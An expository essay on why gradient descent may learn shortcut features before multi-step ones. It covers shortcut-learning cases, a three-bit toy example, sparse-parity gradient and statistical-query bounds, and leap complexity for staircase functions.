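# Why shortcut features may be easier for gradient descent to learn than multi-step reasoning chains

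## What the claim says and what "easier" can mean

Shortcut learning is a common failure in which a neural network does well on data like its training data by relying on a cue that stops working elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects many cases. One network detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and predicted pneumonia largely from that hospital's pneumonia rate.

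The network learned to use the token even though the lungs were also in the picture. A popular explanation is that training finds a cue that takes one operation to compute before it finds a feature that takes several operations in sequence. This explanation combines several claims, and some of them can be false while the others are true.

### Training, features and labels

A neural network is a function built from simple operations (multiply, add, set negative values to zero) whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights. The network takes an input, such as an image, and outputs a prediction. A formula called the loss compares the prediction with the correct answer in the training data, called the label, and gives a number that is small when the prediction is good. Gradient descent then calculates, for every weight, whether a slight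 increase or decrease would lower the loss and by how much, and moves each weight a little in that direction. It repeats this thousands or millions of times. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples, so the method is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. Each step depends only on the immediate effect of small changes, so a change that would help only after three other changes gets little or no push until those changes have been made.

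A feature is any function of the input that a network can compute and use to predict the label, even one as simple as the brightness of one pixel. A core feature determines the label and keeps predicting it when conditions change. A shortcut feature predicts the label in the training data but fails when conditions change. To compute a multi-step feature, a network must produce intermediate results, each of which it uses in the next operation.

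Language has many multi-step features. Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* includes the question "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Answering it takes two lookups, or hops, from Tesla to 86 and then from 86 to radon. The second hop needs the result of the first. A shortcut for questions like this would be to name the element that appears most often near the person's name in the training text, which takes one lookup and would sometimes be correct. However, Greenblatt points out that "17th US president" is such a common phrase that it leads almost directly to Andrew Johnson, so a question built on it has one hop fewer than its wording suggests.

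### A three-bit example

Take three inputs, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each either +1 or −1. The first two are independent fair coin flips. The label is their product, y = x₁x₂, so it is +1 when they match and −1 when they differ. The third bit agrees with the label 90% of the time. Forty typical examples look like this:

| x₁ | x₂ | label y | examples with x₃ = +1 | examples with x₃ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
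| +1 | +1 | +1 | 9 | 1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 9 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 1 | 9 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | 9 | 1 |

For variables like these, the correlation between a feature and the label is just the average of their product, written E[·]:

- x₁ alone: E[x₁y] = E[x₁²x₂] = E[x₂] = 0
- x₂ alone: E[x₂y] = E[x₁] = 0
- x₃ alone: 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8
- the product x₁x₂: E[y²] = 1

The product is the core feature and x₃ is the shortcut. The 36 examples on which x₃ agrees with the label form the majority group, and the other four form the minority group. A network that outputs x₃ scores 90% on these examples. Its score would drop to 50% if x₃ became random, and to 10% if x₃ disagreed with the label as often as it now agrees. A network that outputs the product would score 100% in all three cases.

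These correlations determine the first step of training. Suppose the network is only a weighted sum, f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃, with all weights starting at zero and the usual logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−yf)). The derivative of the average loss with respect to wᵢ is then −½E[xᵢy], so the first step raises w₃ by 0.4 times the step size and leaves w₁ and w₂ unchanged. The comparison is unfair because a weighted sum cannot compute the product of x₁ and x₂. But a bigger network has a related problem, because neither x₁ nor x₂ helps predict the label until some unit inside the network combines them.

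*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) uses the general form of this set-up in its experiments. A core function of one group of input bits determines the label. A simpler function of a second group agrees with the label at a chosen rate λ, and the remaining bits are noise. In many of the runs, λ is 0.9, the core feature is a product of ten bits, and the shortcut is a product of four.

### Steps, robustness and causes

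Someone who calls a feature a shortcut may mean that it takes few operations to compute, that it stops predicting the label under new conditions, or that it has nothing to do with what causes the label. These properties often occur together, but they don't have to.

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that works on fresh data from the same source as the training data but fails on data from a changed source. In their toy task, a network learns to tell stars from moons. The training images show stars only at the top right or bottom left and moons only in the other two corners. At least three rules classify these images correctly: judging the shape, counting the white pixels (moons are smaller), and going by location. A standard fully connected network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer predicted the answer. That failure makes location a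 shortcut under their definition, regardless of how many operations the rule takes. "Shortcuts are easy to learn" is therefore an empirical claim, and it could be false of any particular shortcut.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that deep networks "always learn the easiest possible solution". Without a separate measure of ease, this claim is nearly empty, because whatever a network learned would count as the easiest solution. They know that such a measure is missing, and they list the architecture, the training data, the loss and the optimiser as factors it would have to take into account. Their own toy task shows the effect of architecture, since a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, could not have used the location shortcut.

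Simple features can also be the robust ones. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) trained networks to classify handwritten digits as smaller or greater than 5. In one version, the images carried small watermarks from a bank of patterns specific to each data source. The watermarks predicted the label very well, but a network had to memorise many arbitrary patterns to use them. The networks relied on the shape of the digit, the simpler feature, when trained on a moderate amount of data, but switched to the watermarks when trained on more. The watermarks would be useless on images from a new source, so the extra data made the networks less reliable there.

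Some of the apparent link between shortcuts and simplicity may come from how researchers choose their cases. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of detection methods that assume shortcuts are easier to learn; one flags whatever a deliberately small network can learn. Qiu and colleagues found that the usual benchmarks for such methods pair the core feature with a much simpler shortcut. Because the methods look for simple shortcuts and the datasets are full of them, simple shortcuts are what researchers will find. Steinmann and colleagues add that, depending on the data and the task, networks may take a shortcut that is not inherently easier to learn than the relevant feature.

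The tide and the brightness of the night correlate, but neither causes the other; the phase of the moon drives both. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, use this example to show that a correlation can be non-causal and still stable enough to predict with. They also found that very few machine-learning papers define "spurious" causally. Researchers tend to mean that a correlation is irrelevant to the task, fails to generalise, differs from what a human would use, or does harm.

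Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested whether predictions from causal features hold up better than others when conditions change. For 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and politics, they compared models that used only features that almost certainly influence the target with models that used every feature. The models that used every feature were more accurate in all 16 tasks, in both familiar and new domains. Adding features that the target causes (high blood pressure, when the target is diabetes) also improved accuracy in new domains.

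Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, object that several of the supposedly causal features changed their relation to the target considerably between domains, which a complete and correct set of causes should not do, while many non-causal features barely changed. When they built synthetic data in which the non-causal relations flipped sign at test time, the causal model performed best. The dispute is over what the results on those 16 tasks imply for causal theory. Both sides accept that a non-causal feature can be stable, and a network that uses a stable feature has not taken a shortcut in the sense of Geirhos and colleagues. Calling a feature "core" therefore does not imply that it is a cause. In the three-bit example, the test is whether the 90% stays the same in new data, regardless of whether x₃ is an effect of the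 label or a coincidence of data collection.

### Easier in what sense

Qiu and colleagues complain that papers on shortcuts have "drastically different notions" of ease. In some, ease is measured by how many straight pieces a boundary between the classes needs; in others, by how noisy each feature is compared with the others. Qiu and colleagues measure how long gradient-based training takes to learn the feature, which is the sense closest to the claim about gradient descent.

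A second sense is the number of examples. Marty and colleagues make it precise by treating learning as compression. A rule p costs L(p) bits to describe, plus the bits needed to correct its predictions on each of N training labels, and their idealised learner picks the rule with the lowest total:

total cost = L(p) + N × (average bits per label, given p)

In the three-bit example, a rule based on x₃ with 90% confidence needs about 0.47 bits to encode each label, and the product needs none. If the product takes D more bits to describe, it gives the shorter total description of rule and labels once N exceeds D/0.47, which is about 213 examples for D = 100. Marty and colleagues compared switching points predicted this way with those of trained networks across a range of settings and found a correlation of 0.976.

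The fit is impressive, but it explains less than it may seem to. L(p) was estimated by training networks on one feature at a time and adding up the excess error on new examples along the way, so a "simple" rule is by definition one that a network learns from few examples. The theory predicts when a network will switch features, given how quickly it learns each one alone, but does not explain why one of them is slow to learn.

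When every batch is new, as in Qiu and colleagues' main experiments, counting training steps is equivalent to counting examples, because each step uses a fixed number of new examples. The two measures differ when training passes over one fixed dataset many times.

A feature can also be easier in the sense that a smaller network can compute it. A network needs no hidden units (units between input and output) to compute the bit x₃, but it needs some to compute the product. Qiu and colleagues found that units that learn the shortcut mostly stay with it, and their analysis suggests that a small network may never learn the core feature. But a feature that fits in a small network isn't always quick to learn. Parity, the product of many bits, fits in a shallow network, as *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) notes, but transformers, the architecture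 behind current language models, struggle to learn it on long inputs. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) traces this difficulty to the steepness of the loss around any solution.

These measures all differ from counting operations. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) describes shortcuts as less predictive but more "available", meaning easier for a network to extract from the input. A feature can be available for reasons unrelated to how many steps it takes to compute.

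### What a network can represent and what training finds

A network that computes the product of two bits is easy to build by hand. Since x₁x₂ = |x₁ + x₂| − 1, two hidden units are enough. One outputs x₁ + x₂ when that sum is positive, and the other outputs −(x₁ + x₂) when the sum is negative. Adding their outputs and subtracting 1 gives the correct product on all forty examples. The right weights therefore exist, and the argument about shortcuts concerns only whether gradient descent finds them from a random start.

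There can be a wide gap between what a network can express and what gradient descent learns. *Mind The Gap* (2025) discusses neural compilation, a technique that translates a program directly into a network's weights. Ordinary training often fails to find such solutions, even for relatively simple problems. The networks in the paper learned shallow, parallel algorithms more easily than deep, sequential ones. The gap also appears in function composition, where the output of one lookup becomes the input of the next, as in the Tesla question. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) observes that transformers can express such compositions surprisingly easily, but that many experiments have found them hard to learn by gradient methods.

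Most hardness proofs show that some function in a large class is hard to learn, but do not establish whether a particular function of interest is hard. For a single known function, a contrived initialization can even make learning provably possible. Hardness proofs for one fixed function are recent and rare.

### The argument in five premises

With the terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

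1. The training data contain a shortcut feature that takes few operations and usually agrees with the label, and a core feature that takes several operations in sequence and agrees with the label more often still.
2. Early in training, the gradient pushes the weights toward the shortcut more strongly than toward the core feature, because the parts of the core feature have little or no correlation with the label until the network combines them.
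3. Gradient descent therefore learns the shortcut in fewer steps and from fewer examples.
4. Once the network uses the shortcut, its loss on the majority group is low, and the remaining push toward the core feature is weaker than it would have been without the shortcut.
5. Training stops, or the data run out, before the core feature takes over the predictions.

It follows that the finished network relies on the shortcut and fails where shortcut and label part ways.

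Premise 1 depends on the dataset, and it fails in the watermark experiment. Premise 2 is a mathematical claim that is easily broken by changes to the input distribution. If x₂ is +1 three-quarters of the time instead of half, the correlation of x₁ with the label rises from 0 to 0.5, so gradient descent can start learning part of the product from the first step. Premise 3 doesn't follow from premise 2 alone, because a gradient that is weak at the start may grow quickly later. Without premise 4, the model would learn the shortcut first, but this wouldn't delay its learning of the core feature.

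Premise 5 depends on how much training the network gets. In the three-bit example, a network that outputs x₃ still gets the minority group wrong, so learning the product can always reduce the loss further. If x₃ matched the label on every training example, both features would fit the data perfectly, and the network would not need to learn the product however long it trained on those examples. A trained network's reliance on a shortcut is therefore weak evidence for premises 2 to 4, unless someone has also checked how often the shortcut was wrong in training.

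## Why a feature that joins many inputs gives little gradient at first

Premise 2 was that a shortcut gets a larger gradient than the core feature early in training. In the three-bit example, the core feature had only two parts. With more parts, its gradient is even smaller, and theorists use a problem called parity to calculate how much smaller.

### Parity and near misses

In the k-sparse parity problem, each example has n inputs, each set to +1 or −1 by an independent fair coin flip. The label is the product of k of these inputs, and the same k inputs are used for every example. The problem is called "parity" because the product depends only on whether the number of −1s among those k inputs is even or odd, and "sparse" because k is much smaller than n. The learner is not told which inputs count and has to work this out from labelled examples.

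Suppose the secret inputs are numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a learner guesses 1, 2, 3 and 5. The correlation of this guess with the label is

E[(x₁x₂x₃x₅)(x₁x₂x₃x₄)] = E[x₄x₅] = 0

The shared inputs cancel because the square of ±1 is 1, which leaves a product of independent coin flips. The guess therefore agrees with the label on half of all examples, as often as a guess with no correct inputs. The same cancellation happens for any two different parities. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) points out that this makes the wrong answers indistinguishable from one another. With 101 inputs and k = 4 there are about 4.08 million possible sets, and a learner who tests them one at a time can't tell when a set is nearly right.

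Each unit in a network can give some weight to every input at once, so the network doesn't test sets of inputs one at a time. This gives gradient descent a faint signal.

### The size of the first push

Barak and colleagues calculate the signal for a single hidden unit that adds up all n inputs with weights of 1, and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The loss is −y times the output. The first gradient step then moves weight wᵢ in proportion to

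push on wᵢ = E[y xᵢ · 1(sum > 0)]

where 1(sum > 0) equals 1 if the sum is positive and 0 if it isn't. When input i is one of the secret k, xᵢ cancels against its own copy inside y, and a product of the other k − 1 secret inputs remains. The push therefore depends on how well a product of k − 1 inputs correlates with the sign of the whole sum.

An election with 101 voters makes this easy to work out (an odd number, so that there are no ties).

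- For k = 1 nothing remains after the cancellation, and the push is just the chance that the sum is positive, 0.5.
- For k = 2 one voter remains. A single vote correlates with the result only because it sometimes decides the result, which happens when the other 100 voters split evenly. The chance of that is about 0.080. The push is half of this, 0.040, because 1(sum > 0) is ½ plus half the sign of the sum.
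- For k = 4 three voters remain. Their product correlates with the result only through the difference between two nearly equal chances: that the other 98 voters tie (0.0804), and that one given side leads by exactly two (0.0788). Half the difference is 0.0008, and the push is half of that again, 0.0004 in size.

Each extra input in the product adds one more subtraction of nearly equal numbers, and each subtraction shrinks the result by a factor of about √n, because the distribution of the vote count is smooth over a range of about √n votes. For a product of k inputs, the gradient on a relevant weight is therefore of order n^(−(k−1)/2).

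| k | n^(−(k−1)/2) at n = 100 | push on a relevant input, n = 101 | push on an irrelevant input | examples until sampling error equals the push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.040 | 0.0004 | about 300 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.0004 | 0.00001 | about 3 million |

(For k = 3 this particular unit gets no push at all, because the vote is symmetric. Barak and colleagues note that odd k can require an offset added to the sum.)

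The last column matters most. A batch of B examples gives only an estimate of the push, with a random error of about 0.7/√B. Bigger steps can compensate for a small gradient, and popular optimisers such as Adam rescale the steps automatically, but this magnifies the error along with the signal. Picking the relevant inputs from about a hundred others takes several times more examples than the table shows. Barak and colleagues put the requirement at about n^(k−1) examples, up to logarithmic factors.

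If we add the shortcut bit from the three-bit example, which had a correlation of 0.8 with the label, the gradient on its weight has a magnitude of about 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. That is ten times the gradient on a relevant input's weight when k = 2, and a thousand times when k = 4. Premise 2 is therefore correct for this unit and these inputs.

The exponent from the election example also appears in *Online Learning and Information Exponents* (2024), which studies targets that depend on one hidden direction in d-dimensional data. A randomly initialised unit overlaps with that direction by about d^(−1/2). If the target first correlates with the unit at order k, the gradient's push toward the hidden direction is proportional to the overlap raised to the power k − 1, or about d^(−(k−1)/2).

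### Few examples, many queries

Parity needs very little data in principle. The parity of any wrong set of inputs matches the label half the time, so each example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong sets. After 32 examples, the chance that any wrong set among the 4.08 million candidates still fits every label is below one in a thousand. In general, about k log n examples are enough to identify the right set, yet the gradient calculation for k = 4 gave a requirement in the millions.

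The standard account of this gap uses the statistical query (SQ) model. An SQ learner specifies a function q(x, y) with values between −1 and 1 and receives the average of q over the data, accurate to within a tolerance τ. It never sees individual examples. In the correlational version, CSQ, the learner may request only correlations between the label and a function of the input, E[g(x)y].

Gradient descent comes close to this. With the squared loss ½(f − y)², the derivative with respect to a weight w is

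E[f · ∂f/∂w] − E[y · ∂f/∂w]

The first average does not involve the label. The second is a correlational query with g = ∂f/∂w. Each training step therefore amounts to one query per weight (*On the hardness of learning under symmetries*, 2024). This equivalence is only approximate. CSQ bounds allow worst-case errors in the averages, whereas the errors in a batch are random (*Learning sum of diverse features*, 2024). Two consecutive steps on the same batch can also extract information that no correlational query provides, according to work discussed in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024).

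The lower bound on queries follows from the fact that different parities are uncorrelated. They behave like perpendicular axes, so by a version of Pythagoras's theorem, the squared correlations of any function g with all of them add up to at most 1. So at most 1/τ² parities can have a correlation with g larger than τ, and "zero" is an acceptable reply for all the others. If every reply is zero, each query eliminates at most 1/τ² candidates. With 4.08 million candidates and a tolerance τ of 0.01, that is at most 10,000 per query, so the learner needs about 400 queries. In general, for T queries and fixed k, T/τ² must be at least of order n^k. The broader SQ model doesn't help for parity on coin-flip inputs, because the extra queries it allows concern only the distribution of the inputs, which the learner already knows.

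Estimating an average to within τ takes about 1/τ² examples, so a learner can use its examples for many rough queries or a few precise ones. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a form of gradient descent comes within logarithmic factors of the bound. The method uses only the sign of each gradient entry and ignores entries below a threshold. It needs about n^(k−1) examples in total, which makes about n^k queries, since each example supplies a number for each of the n weights of a unit. But it takes only about log n steps, because the batches are very large. Saying that gradient descent learns a hard feature "slowly" is therefore ambiguous unless it is clear whether that means steps or examples.

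*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) reaches a similar conclusion by bounding how much the gradient changes when the target changes. For a collection H of mutually uncorrelated targets, the variance of the gradient over the choice of target is at most G²/|H| for every architecture, where |H| is the number of targets and G measures how strongly the network's output responds to its weights. When H is large, the gradient at any given point is therefore nearly the same whichever target produced the labels. In the paper's experiment, the secret set could have any size, which gives 2ⁿ candidate targets for n inputs. At around 30 inputs, the network did no better than chance after a reasonable amount of training.

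### What happens when networks train on parity

Training goes much better when k is small. Barak and colleagues trained several kinds of networks on fresh random examples: two-layer networks with 10, 100 or 1,000 hidden units, single units with zigzag or wave-shaped responses, small transformers, and "PolyNets", which multiply several weighted sums. They set n to 10, 20 or 30 and k to 2, 3 or 4, and used batches of 1 to 1,024 examples.

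In all fifteen of their main configurations, and for every combination of these settings, at least one of four learning rates gave perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least five of 25 runs. That is a low bar, but nearly all runs succeeded with large enough batches. Transformers, and networks barely wide enough to express the parity, needed batches of at least 16. The number of steps grew roughly as n^(αk) for a small constant α, so adding inputs to the product increased the number of steps about as much as the theory predicts.

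Most of the training curves have the same odd shape. The error stays near 50% for a long time and then drops quickly. One might suspect that the network stumbles around at random until it happens to hit the answer, but Barak and colleagues found several things that don't fit this:

- Random search succeeds most often right at the start, if only by luck. In a million runs they saw no such early successes.
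- Runs that shared their initial weights but saw different examples finished at similar times, so the delay depends mostly on the starting point.
- Random search in parallel would speed up in proportion to the number of units. The gains from extra width levelled off.
- Standard initial weights land near a correct solution with a probability that shrinks exponentially in n, so a blind search over weights should take far longer than n^(αk) steps.

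Their explanation is that gradient descent amplifies the right weights all along, even while accuracy hardly moves. For example, a simplified PolyNet splits 100 inputs into four groups of 25, with one secret input in each, and multiplies four weighted sums, one per group. Gradient descent then increases the relevant weight in each group at a rate equal to the product of the relevant weights in the other three. If all weights start at 1, the relevant weights share a common value v that grows at the rate v³, while the other weights stay at 1. This gives v = 1/√(1 − 2t), which goes to infinity at t = ½. Three-quarters of the way to that time, v has only doubled, and the network gets about 50.5% of examples right. At 99% of the way, v has reached 10 and accuracy is about 92%. Accuracy plateaus while the four relevant weights are still too small to speed up one another's growth much.

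Barak and colleagues tracked how far the weights of ordinary two-layer networks had moved from their starting values. This distance grew steadily during the plateau, and its growth differed from that seen when training on meaningless labels. A flat loss curve is therefore poor evidence that a network has made no progress on a hard feature. But if training stops during the plateau, the network will perform at chance or, if a shortcut was available, about as well as the shortcut does.

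The experiments cover small problems, and the exponent got worse on larger ones. Barak and colleagues suspect that the weights drift away from the starting point, where the signal is clean, before the network has seen enough data. Their theorem for standard two-layer networks is also narrower than their experiments. It covers only even k, initial weights of exactly ±1, and batches of order n^k, which are large enough for the relevant inputs to emerge in a single step.

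### Ways round the bound

Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for simultaneous equations, solves the same problem almost instantly. If we write +1 as 0 and −1 as 1, multiplication becomes addition with the rule 1 + 1 = 0. Each example then becomes a linear equation in n unknowns, where an unknown is 1 if its input belongs to the secret set and 0 otherwise. *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026) states that elimination on m equations takes about mn² operations. For 101 inputs and 110 examples, this is about a million operations, whether the secret set has 4 members or 50.

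The query bound does not apply to elimination because elimination adds examples to one another, whereas a statistical query evaluates each example separately and then averages the results. *On the Power of Learning from k-Wise Queries* (2017) calls elimination the best-known algorithm that needs queries about several examples at once.

Even SGD can get around the bound if the network's initial weights are specially designed. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved that for any class of functions that some efficient algorithm can learn from examples, there is a network of manageable size that learns the class by SGD on one example at a time. Its initial weights don't depend on the target, and training makes it emulate the other algorithm. Such networks can learn parities with any number of inputs. By contrast, with full gradients and a modest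 amount of noise, no network of manageable size can learn k-sparse parities efficiently unless k stays constant as n grows.

Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* that what SGD can learn depends on the batch size b and the rounding error ρ of the gradients. If b is below 1/(8ρ), SGD on a suitable network can imitate any algorithm that learns from examples. If b is well above log(n)/ρ², SGD can do no more than a statistical query (SQ) learner. With gradients accurate to about ten binary digits, SGD can imitate any such algorithm for batches under 128, and the SQ limit applies only to batches of well over a million.

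A lot of real training uses batches between those two figures or smaller, so the n^k bound isn't proven for it. However, the networks that beat the bound are custom-made. The ordinary networks of Barak and colleagues still showed the familiar growth with k at batch size 1, where emulation is possible in principle. Abbe and Sandon also argue that a single fixed parity is no easier than a random one for an ordinary network, because random initial weights are drawn the same way for every input and so give no advantage to the inputs in the parity. The difficulty of noiseless parity thus comes from training an ordinary network by averaged gradients from a random start, since other algorithms can extract the answer from the data with little computation.

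### Parity with noisy labels

Errors in the labels change this. Elimination has to add up dozens of equations, so the errors accumulate. If 5% of the labels are flipped at random, the sum of 50 labels is correct only 50.3% of the time. *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem* (Bangachev, 2026) places the limit of the simple elimination method at an error rate of about one in n. The flips have little effect on gradients, because they shrink every correlation with the label by the same 10%. Barak and colleagues found that their networks still learned parities with a constant rate of label errors.

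According to *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025), the best known algorithm for the noisy problem still takes time n^(ck) for a constant c below 1, and researchers conjecture that the exponent has to grow in proportion to k. So gradient descent looks much less wasteful with noisy labels than it does when compared with elimination.

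Work from 2026 does not seem to have overturned that belief. *Hardness Amplification for (Sparse) LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and Li, 2026) strengthens the case that the general problem, in which the secret set can have any size, is hard on typical instances, by showing how to turn an algorithm that solves a small fraction of instances into one that solves almost all instances of a smaller version. Bangachev's note gives a slightly better algorithm, but for a different problem, in which each equation involves few inputs and the secret set is large.

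Vardi (2026), in *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE*, considers arbitrary functions of κ unknown inputs out of N, with no label noise. If a standard assumption from lattice cryptography holds, no algorithm can learn all such functions under every input distribution in time far below N^κ, even for quite small κ. Gaussian elimination works on noiseless parity because parity is linear, but most functions of a few inputs aren't. In November 2026 Anthropic published an AI-found attack on lattice-based encryption, but the attack requires a quantum computer (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*), while Vardi's assumption concerns non-quantum algorithms.

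### Parity and reasoning chains

Parity on coin-flip inputs is close to the worst case, and small changes make it far easier to learn, so the n^k bound should not be taken as the difficulty of learning every reasoning chain with k steps. Biased inputs help here, as they did in the three-bit example. If each input is +1 three-quarters of the time, a relevant input's correlation with the label is 0.5³ = 0.125 for k = 4, about 300 times the push of 0.0004 in the table. Daniely and Malach (2020), in *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, proved that networks trained by gradient descent learn parities under certain input distributions, and Barak and colleagues observe that those distributions reveal information about which inputs matter. *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2022) studies a more general setting, in which the label depends on patterns that stand out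 in the inputs. Gradient descent finds those patterns, but the SQ lower bound applies again once the inputs lose this structure.

Parity is also unusual because no smaller subset of its inputs correlates with the label. Many other functions that join several inputs have simpler terms that do correlate with it, and a network can learn from those before it has the rest. *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023) proves that the CSQ bound for such functions depends on the leap. The leap is the largest number of new inputs that the learner has to discover at once, which for parity is all k.

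Parity also does not require many sequential steps. One unit can add up the k inputs and pass the sum through a zigzag function, as the single-unit networks of Barak and colleagues did. The bound therefore reflects how many inputs a learner has to find together, and does not directly measure how many sequential operations the task requires.

The Tesla question needs two lookups in sequence. But a training corpus is likely to state Tesla's age at death and the atomic number of radon in sentences unrelated to the question, so a model gets a separate gradient for each fact. Some chains do resemble parity, and the composition of several unknown permutations has its own lower bound. A chain gets a weak early gradient only if the training data provide no separate signal for its individual links.

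## When the steps of a chain can be learned one at a time

The product of four inputs is hard to learn because no smaller part of it correlates with the label. If the target also contains those smaller parts as separate terms, most of the difficulty disappears. Suppose z₁ to z₄ are four relevant inputs at unknown positions among d inputs in total, all independent coin flips of ±1, and compare two targets:

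- the product: z₁z₂z₃z₄
- the staircase: z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄

The staircase looks like more work, because it contains the same product and three further terms. But for d = 100, theory puts its cost on the order of a hundred training steps, and that of the bare product on the order of a million. (The staircase can take values other than ±1, so the network predicts a number and the loss is the squared error.)

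### Partial credit

A network that always outputs 0 has a mean squared error of 4 on the staircase, 1 for each term, because the terms are uncorrelated. Outputting z₁ reduces the error to 3, and outputting z₁ + z₁z₂ reduces it to 2. The error on the product starts at 1, and no function that leaves out one of the four inputs can lower it.

The gradients follow the same pattern. For the hidden unit from the election example, the first term of the staircase gives z₁ a push of 0.5, and the second gives z₂ a push of only 0.040. But as the weight on z₁ grows, so does the push on z₂. When the weight reaches 10, voter 1 has ten votes and decides about two-thirds of all elections, and the push on z₂ is 0.34. Once z₁ and z₂ both have large weights, the third term gives z₃ a larger push (in units with an offset, since the product is odd), and the fourth term then does the same for z₄.

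A learner can get partial credit from ±1 labels too. If y is +1 only when all four inputs are +1, then E[zᵢy] = 0.125 for each of the four, however large d is. The label depends on the four inputs jointly, as in parity, but here a learner can find them one at a time.

### Leap complexity

The leap, which for parity was simply k, has an exact definition for any function of ±1 inputs. Write the function as a sum of products of inputs, which is possible in exactly one way. Put the terms in some order and count, for each term, the inputs that no earlier term contains. The leap is the largest of these counts, in the order that makes this largest count as small as possible:

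Leap = min over orderings of max over i of |Sᵢ \ (S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sᵢ₋₁)|

where Sᵢ is the set of inputs in the i-th term.

| target | new inputs per term, best order | leap |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 |
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₃z₄ | 1, 1, 2 | 2 |
| z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆z₇ | 1, 2, 4 | 4 |
| z₁ + z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆z₇ | 1, 6 | 6 |
| z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆z₇ | 7 | 7 |

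The second target has single-input terms and a product of four inputs, with nothing in between. It still has leap 1, because the network has already learned from the single-input terms which inputs matter.

In *The merged-staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022) gave that name to the property of having leap 1. They proved that, when very wide two-layer networks are trained on fresh examples, a number of examples proportional to d is enough to learn almost every function with this property, but not enough to learn any function without it. Some functions with the property are exceptions because they have exact symmetries. In z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₁z₂z₃, for example, the three inputs are interchangeable, so their weights grow together and SGD takes much longer to separate them.

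The sequel, *SGD learning on neural networks*, conjectures that SGD needs about d^max(leap−1, 1) steps. Each step computes d derivatives per hidden unit, so the total computing time is about d^max(leap, 2), up to logarithmic factors. The conjecture applies to ordinary fully connected networks with randomly oriented initial weights, squared loss and a new example at every step. It assumes that the number of relevant inputs stays fixed as d grows, and allows for rare exceptions like the symmetric one above.

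Only parts of the conjecture have been proved. For leaps above 1, the theorem covers two-layer networks trained on normally distributed inputs, where the target's terms are nested and each adds at least two new factors. It also assumes a modified training procedure that trains the layers one after the other and stops the weights from growing too large. Even then, the proof that the network goes on to fit the whole target covers only simple cases such as z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃z₄. The CSQ lower bound is d^leap on ±1 inputs, but it doesn't strictly apply to SGD. So for ±1 inputs and leaps above 1, the conjecture rests on that bound, the proof for normally distributed inputs, and experiments.

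The leap also measures only how hard it is to find the inputs. Suppose the target is z₁ + 2z₂ + 3z₃ + … + Pz_P, plus the product of some subset of the same P inputs. The leap is 1, because the linear terms reveal every input. But if P is large, the network still has to compute a long parity over inputs it has already found, and *SGD learning on neural networks* notes that this may be hard. A similar problem appeared on a small scale in one of its experiments, with normally distributed inputs and the target z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃. A two-layer network quickly found the three inputs but had difficulty fitting the terms, while a five-layer network got a better fit sooner.

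### Plateaus and drops

When a target has several leaps, its loss curve looks like a flight of stairs. *SGD learning on neural networks* shows this for d = 100 and the target

z₁ + z₁z₂⋯z₅ + z₁z₂⋯z₉ + z₁z₂⋯z₁₄

The network had 300 hidden units, and SGD trained both layers at once with a constant step size and none of the modifications that the proofs require. It picked up the terms one after another:

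| term | new inputs | steps to find them, roughly | order of magnitude at d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 1 | d | a hundred |
| z₁z₂⋯z₅ | 4 | d³ | a million |
| z₁z₂⋯z₉ | 4 | d³ | a million |
| z₁z₂⋯z₁₄ | 5 | d⁴ | a hundred million |

The last leap takes up nearly all the training time, which is why only the largest leap appears in the conjecture. If the target were just the product of all fourteen inputs, the leap would be 14, and the conjecture would give d¹³, or 10²⁶ steps.

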